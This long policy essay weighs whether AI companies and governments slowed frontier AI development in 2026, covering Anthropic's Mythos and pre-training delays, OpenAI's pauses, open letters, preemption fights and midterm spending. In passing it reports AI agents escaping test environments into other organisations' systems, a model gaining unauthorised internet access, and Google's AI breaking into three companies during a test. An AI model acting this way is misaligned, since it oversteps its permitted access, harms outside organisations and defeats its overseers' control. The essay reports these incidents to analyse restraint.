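The Mythos delay is the best evidence of restraint in the table. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for under $50 a run. Anthropic held the model back because of these abilities, months before the summer's attacks by AI agents. Amodei later wrote that the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches). An unauthorised group still gained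 access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations about a similar decision from before the race had really begun. Anthropic, he said, delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it wasn't sure the technology was safe. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023. A rival therefore reached the public first, which is the loss the structural view predicts. But Anthropic survived and was still willing to delay Mythos three years later.

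OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents. Kahn (2026) links the two-week pause in August to the Hugging Face attack. The start date that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives for the largest run means the company also delayed its most expensive new project. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI stopped work on its most powerful models in September after one of them gained unauthorised access to the internet. These decisions slowed OpenAI down, but it also had legal and political reasons to stop after the attacks, so the pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than the Mythos delay.

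The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned release before customers had used the model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI may have lost only about two months of sales of one model, since Zvi was already reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #197* in early December. He found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways. If OpenAI's fixes for unauthorised behaviour made it less useful, the company also gave up some quality, but there could be other explanations.

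Google's handling of Argon is weaker evidence of restraint. 9to5Google reported on 30 September that Google had announced the model, with access restricted at first. About a month later, Zvi listed it as still in its evaluation period. Limiting access lets a company find problems before they spread, but software companies often limit early access to products that pose no unusual danger.

Meta also says it delayed a launch for safety. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay in September while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. His account could be sincere, but it is also a convenient example for someone arguing against an industry-wide rule.

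### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Anthropic announced the delay to pre-training alongside several other measures. The company had decided that it needed better security and alignment to train its next generation of models.

The security work mainly protects the model's weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and may be able to remove its safeguards. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and replaced some outside software with its own. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has been reviewing its training data to improve alignment.

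Anthropic had already moved dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring from teams working on pre-training, reinforcement learning and running its models. More than 100 others are now following. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the second group includes several of the most senior leaders of capability work. The move is more significant than the number suggests because, unlike hiring 100 new safety researchers, it takes some of the people best able to make Anthropic's models stronger away from that work.

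Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests. It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model as well, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Unlike delaying a public release, this also limits the risks of using a model inside the company.

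Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic is still improving its methods. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week delay will slow the arrival of dangerous AI by only two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. The estimate comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, and he thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is probably this small mainly because an AI model that starts training in January can use improvements found during the delay, so it may be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

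A company could lose six weeks of sales of its next model and barely change when dangerous AI arrives, so the delay could set Anthropic back by more than the two or three days in the estimate. The delay could also reduce the danger without slowing AI, if better security stops someone from stealing the weights.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's rule against using a new model for capability research during its first 14 days could do more than the longer delay to pre-training. Researchers can continue that work with older models, but without the extra speed the newest model would have given them.

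If a company finishes a better model every 60 days, a 14-day wait leaves it 46 days to use each one for capability research before the next arrives. A 60-day wait would prevent it from ever using its newest model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the 14-day wait he has adopted is about a quarter of the minimum he proposes. He calls his rule an experiment and says the wait may grow longer.

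Lifland estimates the effects of keeping such a rule for as long as AI is speeding up AI research:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. If a company could avoid the wait by describing a new model as a minor update, the effect would be smaller.

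The rule is also hard to check. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic hasn't said that anyone will log which jobs use the new model or publish the log. An embedded evaluator could inspect such a log, and Amodei suggests evaluators could judge which research qualifies for the exemption for safety work.

### What the prospectus had already said

Anthropic had disclosed a delay five weeks before Amodei's essay. In its prospectus, published on 26 October, it said it had "recently" decided to postpone pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay, and the dates and reasons match. Anthropic must therefore have made the decision before its shares went on sale. Because investors could already read about the delay, it is harder to attribute the rise in the shares on 30 November to it.

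The delay can be consistent with Zvi's reading that the prospectus rules out pacing by Anthropic alone. Anthropic postponed one stage of one model until it met a particular standard, whereas pacing could take years. Anthropic could accept such a delay and still refuse to fall steadily behind its rivals.

Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason for the delay, since a stolen model would help its rivals. Amodei's essay mentions both security and alignment, while the only reason Tech Trenches reports from the prospectus is protection against theft. Either Anthropic broadened the purpose of the delay after October, or it gave investors only the more commercial part of the explanation.

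The 14-day wait is harder to reconcile with the prospectus because it slows the AI-assisted research that, in Zvi's reading, Anthropic's business plan depends on. Anthropic may have chosen such a short wait because it was willing to slow that plan unilaterally, but only slightly.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) explains why Anthropic might limit itself in this way. Suppose AI development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Anthropic would then make the world less safe by stopping alone. These percentages are illustrative and depend on Anthropic being much more careful than its rivals. The comparison also covers only racing and stopping. A six-week delay would be worthwhile if it raised Anthropic's 80% to 82% and barely changed its chance of staying ahead.

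### Can anyone tell whether the delay was real?

Another commenter on the same post asks whether Anthropic is delaying anything. The company might have just finished pre-training one set of models and planned to spend these weeks refining them. In that case, it would have lost little by promising not to start another run. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the run begin.

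There are two reasons to believe Anthropic. Even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably changed something in its schedule, given the legal risk of a false prospectus. Employees would also know if the schedule had never changed, and one of them might say so. But the delay could have been both real and convenient, for example if Anthropic made it partly because its staff were busy with other models.

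METR's evaluators worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, leaving before the month pre-training was due to start. An evaluator with access to training schedules in January could check whether the run begins when Anthropic says it does, and whether the company has met its new standard by then. Anthropic currently interprets the standard itself and decides when it has met it.

### What the delays cost

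Lotz notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays". The companies have an interest in saying this, but it is plausible because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

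So far, the delay to pre-training has had little visible effect on what Anthropic sells. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. A model that begins pre-training in January would not have earned money in November even without the delay, so any lost sales will come in 2027, when the model reaches customers later than planned. Such a delay therefore costs a company little at first, and a company that wants to look careful before an important event may prefer it to withdrawing a product.

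Critics who say that companies mostly hold back after incidents are right about OpenAI, whose August and September pauses followed breaches. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI withheld it after tests. The criticism fits Anthropic less well, because it held back Mythos before the summer's incidents and says that no incident caused the November delay. But every decision in the table except the one on Mythos came after the Hugging Face attack, which increased pressure on the whole industry. Anthropic may not have needed an incident of its own, because OpenAI's had already shown what could go wrong.

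Rivals were also slowing down when Anthropic made its decision. OpenAI had paused much of its most advanced work in September and cancelled its October release, so Anthropic looked less likely to lose its lead by delaying. But the delay has outlasted that lull. By early December, OpenAI had a new frontier model on the market. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei published his essay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's recent progress to AI that improves itself. If Anthropic extends the delay in January while both rivals are moving quickly, it will be much harder to argue that it delayed because the timing was convenient.

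The delays were short compared with the four years or more that a common rule would add in Gan's model. The longest delay in 2026, about four months, was to the public release of a finished model. No company gave up a whole generation of models or promised to stay behind its rivals for the sake of safety.

The public record also leaves out decisions to carry on. According to KTVU, Google's AI broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Without that inquiry, outsiders might never have known that Google faced a choice about whether to slow down. The eight decisions in the table therefore don't show how often companies hold back.

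## Whether warnings slow AI development or redirect it

Most of the delays of 2026 came after public warnings about AI. The warnings may not have caused the delays, because there were also accidents, threats of legislation and, for Anthropic, a share sale that year.

### Four possible effects

Suppose a company has 900 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers, and would finish its next model in 12 months if nobody warned it about anything. A warning could have any of these effects:

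| Effect | Capability researchers | Safety researchers | Time to next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 900 | 100 | 12 months |
| Slows work | 900 | 100 | 15 months, because the company waits for safety tests |
| Changes what people work on | 900 | 200 | 12 months |
| Speeds work up | 1,100 | 100 | 10 months, because talk of powerful AI attracts staff and money |

Outsiders see only what a company did after a warning, so they have to guess what it would have done without one. If a model takes 12 months to build, the warning may have had no effect, or it may have added three months while better research tools saved three.

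A single warning can have several of these effects. It might persuade one company to wait and an investor to back that company's rival. Redirection can also slow capability work, but only if the extra safety researchers come from capability teams.

### Companies founded on a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned since the 2000s that AI much more intelligent than people could kill everyone. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

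The history of the three companies partly supports him:

- **DeepMind:** Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of its founders, used a 2010 conference run by Yudkowsky's institute to reach the investor Peter Thiel, who became an early backer. Legg said the following year that AI was his number one risk for the century.
- **OpenAI:** Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December.
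- **Anthropic:** Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016. He and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to make AI less dangerous than it would be if their company didn't exist.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the founders were worried partly about what an existing company would do, and responded by creating another competitor.

It is harder to say how much this sped up AI. University researchers made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition that drew the industry's attention to neural networks, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Neither group was trying to prevent a catastrophe, so somebody would probably have built large language models without Yudkowsky's writing. But OpenAI trained unusually large ones early, and its release of ChatGPT set off the commercial race. The warnings probably brought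 powerful AI forward, but nobody can say whether by months or years.

Altman's remark is good evidence of why he and his colleagues started OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about the whole field, and he may have enjoyed telling a critic of AI development how much the critic had helped it along.

### How a warning becomes a reason to race

Anyone who believes that AI will be extremely powerful and that somebody will build it has a reason to want the most responsible people to build it first. Most developers think they are those people. Warnings strengthen the belief that AI will be powerful, but without a credible way to stop everyone, they do not weaken the belief that somebody will build it.

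Amodei rejects stopping AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described his September 2026 proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Trump had rejected the proposed slowdown on the grounds that AI was a contest to win. Both responses show how easily people can interpret a call for restraint as a competitive move, but they don't show that the proposal made either government speed up AI development, since both already saw AI as a contest.

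The comparison with nuclear weapons can also support either pausing AI development or pursuing it. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a letter to pause AI development, citing the head of the CIA, who had likened AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". But in the 1940s, fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States to build one.

A detailed warning could also help rivals develop AI faster. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving other developers "a roadmap" for speeding up. He accepted that the redactions made METR's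 work harder to check. People who warn about AI often have to choose whether to publish evidence that would convince a sceptic but may also help a competitor.

A warning may be less likely to encourage an AI race if it describes the race itself as the danger. In a 2018 survey experiment with 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave people different short texts about AI and relations with China. Those who read about the dangers of an arms race agreed more strongly with cooperating with China than with investing more in military AI.

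Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about AI wiping out humanity made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't make them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. But people who worry more about catastrophe may not support restraint, and headline readers have much less to lose from a slowdown than AI companies do.

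The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is closer to the decision a company faces. Participants responded much more to their opponent's choices than to an increase in an already high risk. This suggests that telling a company its rivals are slowing down may do more to slow it than telling it the danger is greater than it thought.

### Warnings as sales pitches

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* accuses AI companies of profiting from their own warnings. Amodei published a long essay about AI's dangers in January 2026, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The article argues that each part of the essay also appeals to investors: if AI is the most consequential technology in history, it is worth owning; if Anthropic is the responsible developer, investors have a reason to prefer it; and if China is catching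 up, investing is patriotic.

The timing is weak evidence, because companies usually negotiate such large investments for longer than 17 days. Anthropic has also raised money so often that almost any essay by Amodei would have appeared near a funding round. The argument about what investors hear is stronger, because a warning that AI could soon do most human work also implies enormous sales.

Tech Trenches makes the same charge about the November essay and says it has heard this "song" since 2019, probably referring to OpenAI's decision that year to initially withhold its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. GPT-2 looks harmless now. People who remember several such warnings may discount the next one, even if it is accurate.

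Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest, because Amodei called for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose his preferences. Some people who issue warnings also have nothing to sell. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity vested, and warned that companies were racing to build systems they might not be able to control.

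A sincere warning can still speed up AI development, because investors can act on the forecast and ignore the request for caution. Both sides of this argument therefore tend to overestimate how much a warning's sincerity matters to its effect.

### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause training more powerful models for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that independent experts would audit, and wanted governments to impose the pause if developers refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

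No frontier developer agreed to pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Musk had set up xAI in the same month he signed the letter. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he also said the letter lacked technical nuance. OpenAI therefore did part of what the signatories wanted, but apparently for its own reasons, so its decision doesn't show that the letter worked.

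The clearest changes happened outside the companies. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments announced institutes to test advanced models. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, although the Paris organisers called theirs an "AI Action Summit".

The letter was only one possible cause. ChatGPT had shown millions of people what AI could do, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, and leading researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All of this probably helped. But the letter's main request failed, and the new institutes added safety work without reducing capability work.

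The idea of pausing also survived in companies' promises to pause later. Anthropic first made its promise six months after the letter, and critics could still judge the company by that promise even after it dropped the commitment in February 2026. Sanders quoted the promise in his letter that August, along with similar ones from Meta and OpenAI, and told the companies it was time to keep them.

Amodei still thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. He says the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models at the time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

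This is a good argument about alignment research, but the 2023 signatories also wanted time to build auditing and government oversight. That work didn't require a deceptive model to study. Amodei now gives public deliberation as another reason for pacing, and much of that deliberation could have started earlier. If models become worth studying only shortly before they become dangerous, his argument also leaves little time to act.

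### The warnings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers got out of their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. Until then, most warnings about losing control of AI had been about future models. Business Standard attributes the change in the debate partly to these incidents, because they involved existing models in real systems.

Staff at AI companies and people outside them also signed a letter that summer called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the letter called for the ability to slow development later, a much smaller request than an immediate pause. Someone unsure whether a slowdown was necessary could therefore sign it.

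The signatories agreed on little else. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks things will probably go extremely well if people are even moderately prudent. Ball had in mind a temporary slowdown that would leave AI progressing much faster than it was at the time. A letter that both could sign shows broad support for being able to slow AI development, but not for slowing it at any particular moment.

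Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that nobody should be doing capability research at a frontier developer. He said companies were not in a prisoner's dilemma, since the danger was great enough to justify one company stopping alone, and its decision would make it easier for others to stop. Zvi didn't agree yet, but said he was much less confident in his disagreement than he had been two weeks earlier.

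More warnings followed from inside the companies. In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the industry must keep safety work level with faster progress or slow down together when necessary. Jon Benton and then Coxon left Anthropic and publicly criticised the industry. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

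Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He doesn't credit anyone else's warning, but earlier warnings may have made his own easier to issue. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation had made concern about safety mainstream, so the public was ready to listen.

OpenAI paused training in August, before Amodei's essay, so the essay can't have caused that pause. The staff letter might have contributed, but OpenAI also had an attack to answer for and would probably have paused without the letter.

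Anthropic's delay to pre-training is a better candidate for a warning that worked, since it came after the essay and WPXI reports that no specific incident prompted it. Amodei both issued the warning and ran the company that acted on it. He would have found it embarrassing never to delay anything after asking the whole industry to slow down, so a warning may be most effective when it commits the person who gives it to act.

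The evidence for redirection is stronger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the documented workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September. This was the largest absolute increase among its major research areas, and growth accelerated significantly after OpenAI responded to the July incident. The extra work came partly from new staff and partly from researchers who had moved from other areas.

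If safety accounted for 10% of OpenAI's research time in January and the total didn't change, a 77% increase would bring safety to 17.7% and cut the time for other research by about 9%. If new staff did all the extra safety work, other research would lose no time. OpenAI hasn't given the split.

A company could move a meaningful number of people to safety work and still speed up its capability research, because AI could make up for the people who moved. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

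Anthropic's warnings have also led to further proposals. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that within hours of Amodei's November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman suggested flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people AI should become. Such limits would change how far AI development goes, but they wouldn't necessarily slow progress up to that point.

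Meanwhile, companies kept releasing new models. In one week of November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of AI models, and Meta, Baidu and Thinking Machines Lab released cheaper ones, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI still built a powerful hacking model, but reduced the risk of misuse by selling it only to security customers it had approved.

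### Did progress slow down after the warnings?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score for each AI model, which shows how fast the best models improve. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports that progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in early 2024, about a year after the open letter. So the letter didn't cause a lasting slowdown. It is also unlikely to have caused the acceleration. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, link the faster improvement to the reasoning feature that developers began adding to their models in late 2024.

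Growth in new computing capacity slowed after the same letter. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity the industry adds each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Neither this slowdown nor the acceleration in test scores shows what effect the letter had. Growth in computing would probably have slowed anyway after the rush that followed ChatGPT.

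The index hasn't slowed since the warnings of 2026 either. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November, 5 points above the previous high of 169. GPT-6 Astra held that earlier record, and OpenAI had begun to release it on 3 September. At the earlier trend, which Epoch put at about 14 points a year, the record would have risen by 2.6 points over those 67 days.

That difference is too small to prove an acceleration. Bogaart and colleagues call the new score "just one data point". Epoch had also recently changed how it calculates scores, and Lee reports a score of only 166 for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch's two figures for Astra differ by more than half of the new record's lead.

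A company's internal progress can also differ from what the public index shows. If a warning led every company to withhold its best model, the record would stop rising even while development continued at full speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi similarly argues that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but that its unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

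METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal test scores, data about training and about 15 interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Test scores alone had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while this assessment was under way.

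METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, although this figure is very uncertain. The tests favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the overall improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

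These results are strong evidence that years of warnings didn't stop AI progress from accelerating, but they can't show that the warnings had no effect. If warnings reduced Anthropic's rate of progress by a fifth over the year, its test scores would have improved about 2.4 times as fast as before without them, instead of 1.9 times. Both numbers are well within METR's interval, so warnings could have slowed progress substantially without these results revealing it.

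Forecasts don't provide a reliable baseline either. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If informed people misjudged the year by this much, nobody could have predicted the pace of AI development in the absence of warnings accurately enough to detect a difference of 10 or 20%.

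Almost all of the period METR studied also came before Amodei's essay, which he published less than seven weeks before the assessment ended on 29 October. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Work on the third must have been well under way before anyone at Anthropic could respond to the essay. Fable 5.2 came out only eight weeks after the essay. The model that Anthropic delayed won't begin pre-training until January, so any effect of the delay on public test scores will appear later in 2027.

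A more direct measure could reveal a slowdown sooner. OpenAI has proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after pre-training. Zvi reports that OpenAI published its own figures and suggested that they could help the industry pace development. If every frontier developer published these figures, outsiders could see whether pre-training had slowed without waiting for a release. The figures still wouldn't capture improvements from later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress.

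## Whether governments restrain AI development or speed it up

A company that delays its model can't make its rivals wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, while Anthropic was postponing its next model. A government can bind every developer in its territory at once, so it could relieve much of the competitive pressure on companies. It could also add to that pressure by favouring speed.

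Government measures can require disclosure, safeguards or delay. If tests show that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a company under a disclosure law must publish the result but can then release the model. Under a safeguards law, it must first block that kind of help. Under a delay law, it must wait, for example until an agency has examined the model. Only safeguards and delay count as restraint here, because disclosure may embarrass a company into taking more care but doesn't oblige it to give anything up.

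### Why governments might favour speed

Rivalry between states creates much the same problem as rivalry between companies. If the United States slows its developers and China doesn't, the United States loses part of its lead and removes only part of the danger. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A three-month delay to all American models would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. It could also hurt the economy. Martin cites a projection that AI investment will reach as much as 2.5% of US GDP in 2027.

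Rivalry also makes governments more eager to slow other countries than themselves. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both US parties for tighter controls on sales of AI chips to China. Such controls restrain AI development only abroad.

Lobbying is another possible source of bias, as Olson's reasoning suggests. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes how a political group called Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of raising a very large fund, spending it against candidates who oppose the industry, and supporting friendly candidates in both parties. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, says the aim was to intimidate lawmakers into leaving AI safety alone. If she is right, the money's greatest effect may be to keep bills from being introduced,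 which election results would not show.

Slow lawmaking can also favour faster AI development, regardless of what officials want. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares lawmakers to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission couldn't enforce those rules until August 2026.

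Amodei says Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025 because more detailed rules might have missed the most serious risks. That is reasonable, though disclosure was also the easiest requirement for a developer to meet. He now thinks governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology, and he wants binding rules.

### Decisions that favoured speed

Trump's refusal to slow AI is a clear case of a government choosing speed. In September 2026 he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. In a post quoted in MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's new name for AI.

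China's state-run Global Times had some reason to portray Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back, since he wanted the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. But hostility to this plan doesn't show whether the Chinese government would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries.

In July 2026, the European Union postponed its duties for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The National Law Review reported that month that the duties would start in December 2027 and August 2028 instead of August 2026 and August 2027. The postponement is only weak evidence about frontier development, because these duties mostly concern particular uses of AI. Slow rule-making was also part of the cause, since the technical standards that companies needed to follow weren't ready.

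In the United States, much of the fight has been over preemption, which means that federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Trump administration then tried other routes:

- **December 2025:** Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.
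- **March 2026:** the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws.
- **July 2026:** the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override state laws that conflict with them, such as Colorado's.

Members of both parties in the House drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A group of 203 state lawmakers wrote to oppose it. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

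None of this has become a statute, but pressure from Washington has helped weaken state rules. Fiefia's own bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Utah Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over a 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with one based mainly on notices before any court ruled. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

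Politicians in both parties have opposed or weakened AI rules. A Republican White House opposed a Republican's bill in Utah, and a Democratic governor signed the weaker law in Colorado. Yet the 99–1 Senate vote shows that hardly any senators would openly support banning state rules without a federal law to replace them.

A single national rule could also spare companies from conflicting state rules, a benefit unrelated to the speed of AI development. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses. A national rule could be as strict as the strictest state's, so a company that asks for one isn't necessarily trying to avoid restraint.

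### Who spent money on the midterms

In the November 2026 midterm elections, AI companies and their backers funded groups that supported different approaches to AI regulation. Leading the Future, which got much of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, supported candidates who wanted one national set of rules. Public First supported candidates who wanted stricter oversight. It raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, while Leading the Future raised $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

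CNBC added up what groups on both sides had reported spending on federal candidates by 20 October. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* gives these figures:

| | Primaries | General election | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | $26 million | $8 million | $34 million |
| Groups favouring stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million | $39 million |

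CNBC puts the overall total at about $78.5 million, $5.5 million more than the sum of these figures. The figures also leave out state elections, for which Meta alone had announced $65 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

The side that wanted stronger safeguards therefore spent slightly more on federal candidates, so political money supports restraint as well as speed. But Anthropic is part of the industry, so its spending doesn't show that the wider public has overcome the difficulty of organising that Olson described.

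The spending also produced fewer victories than donors might have hoped. The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a New York seat in the House. An Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, while a Leading the Future committee spent $8.3 million against him. He lost 39% to 35%. In South Carolina, two committees spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate who lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

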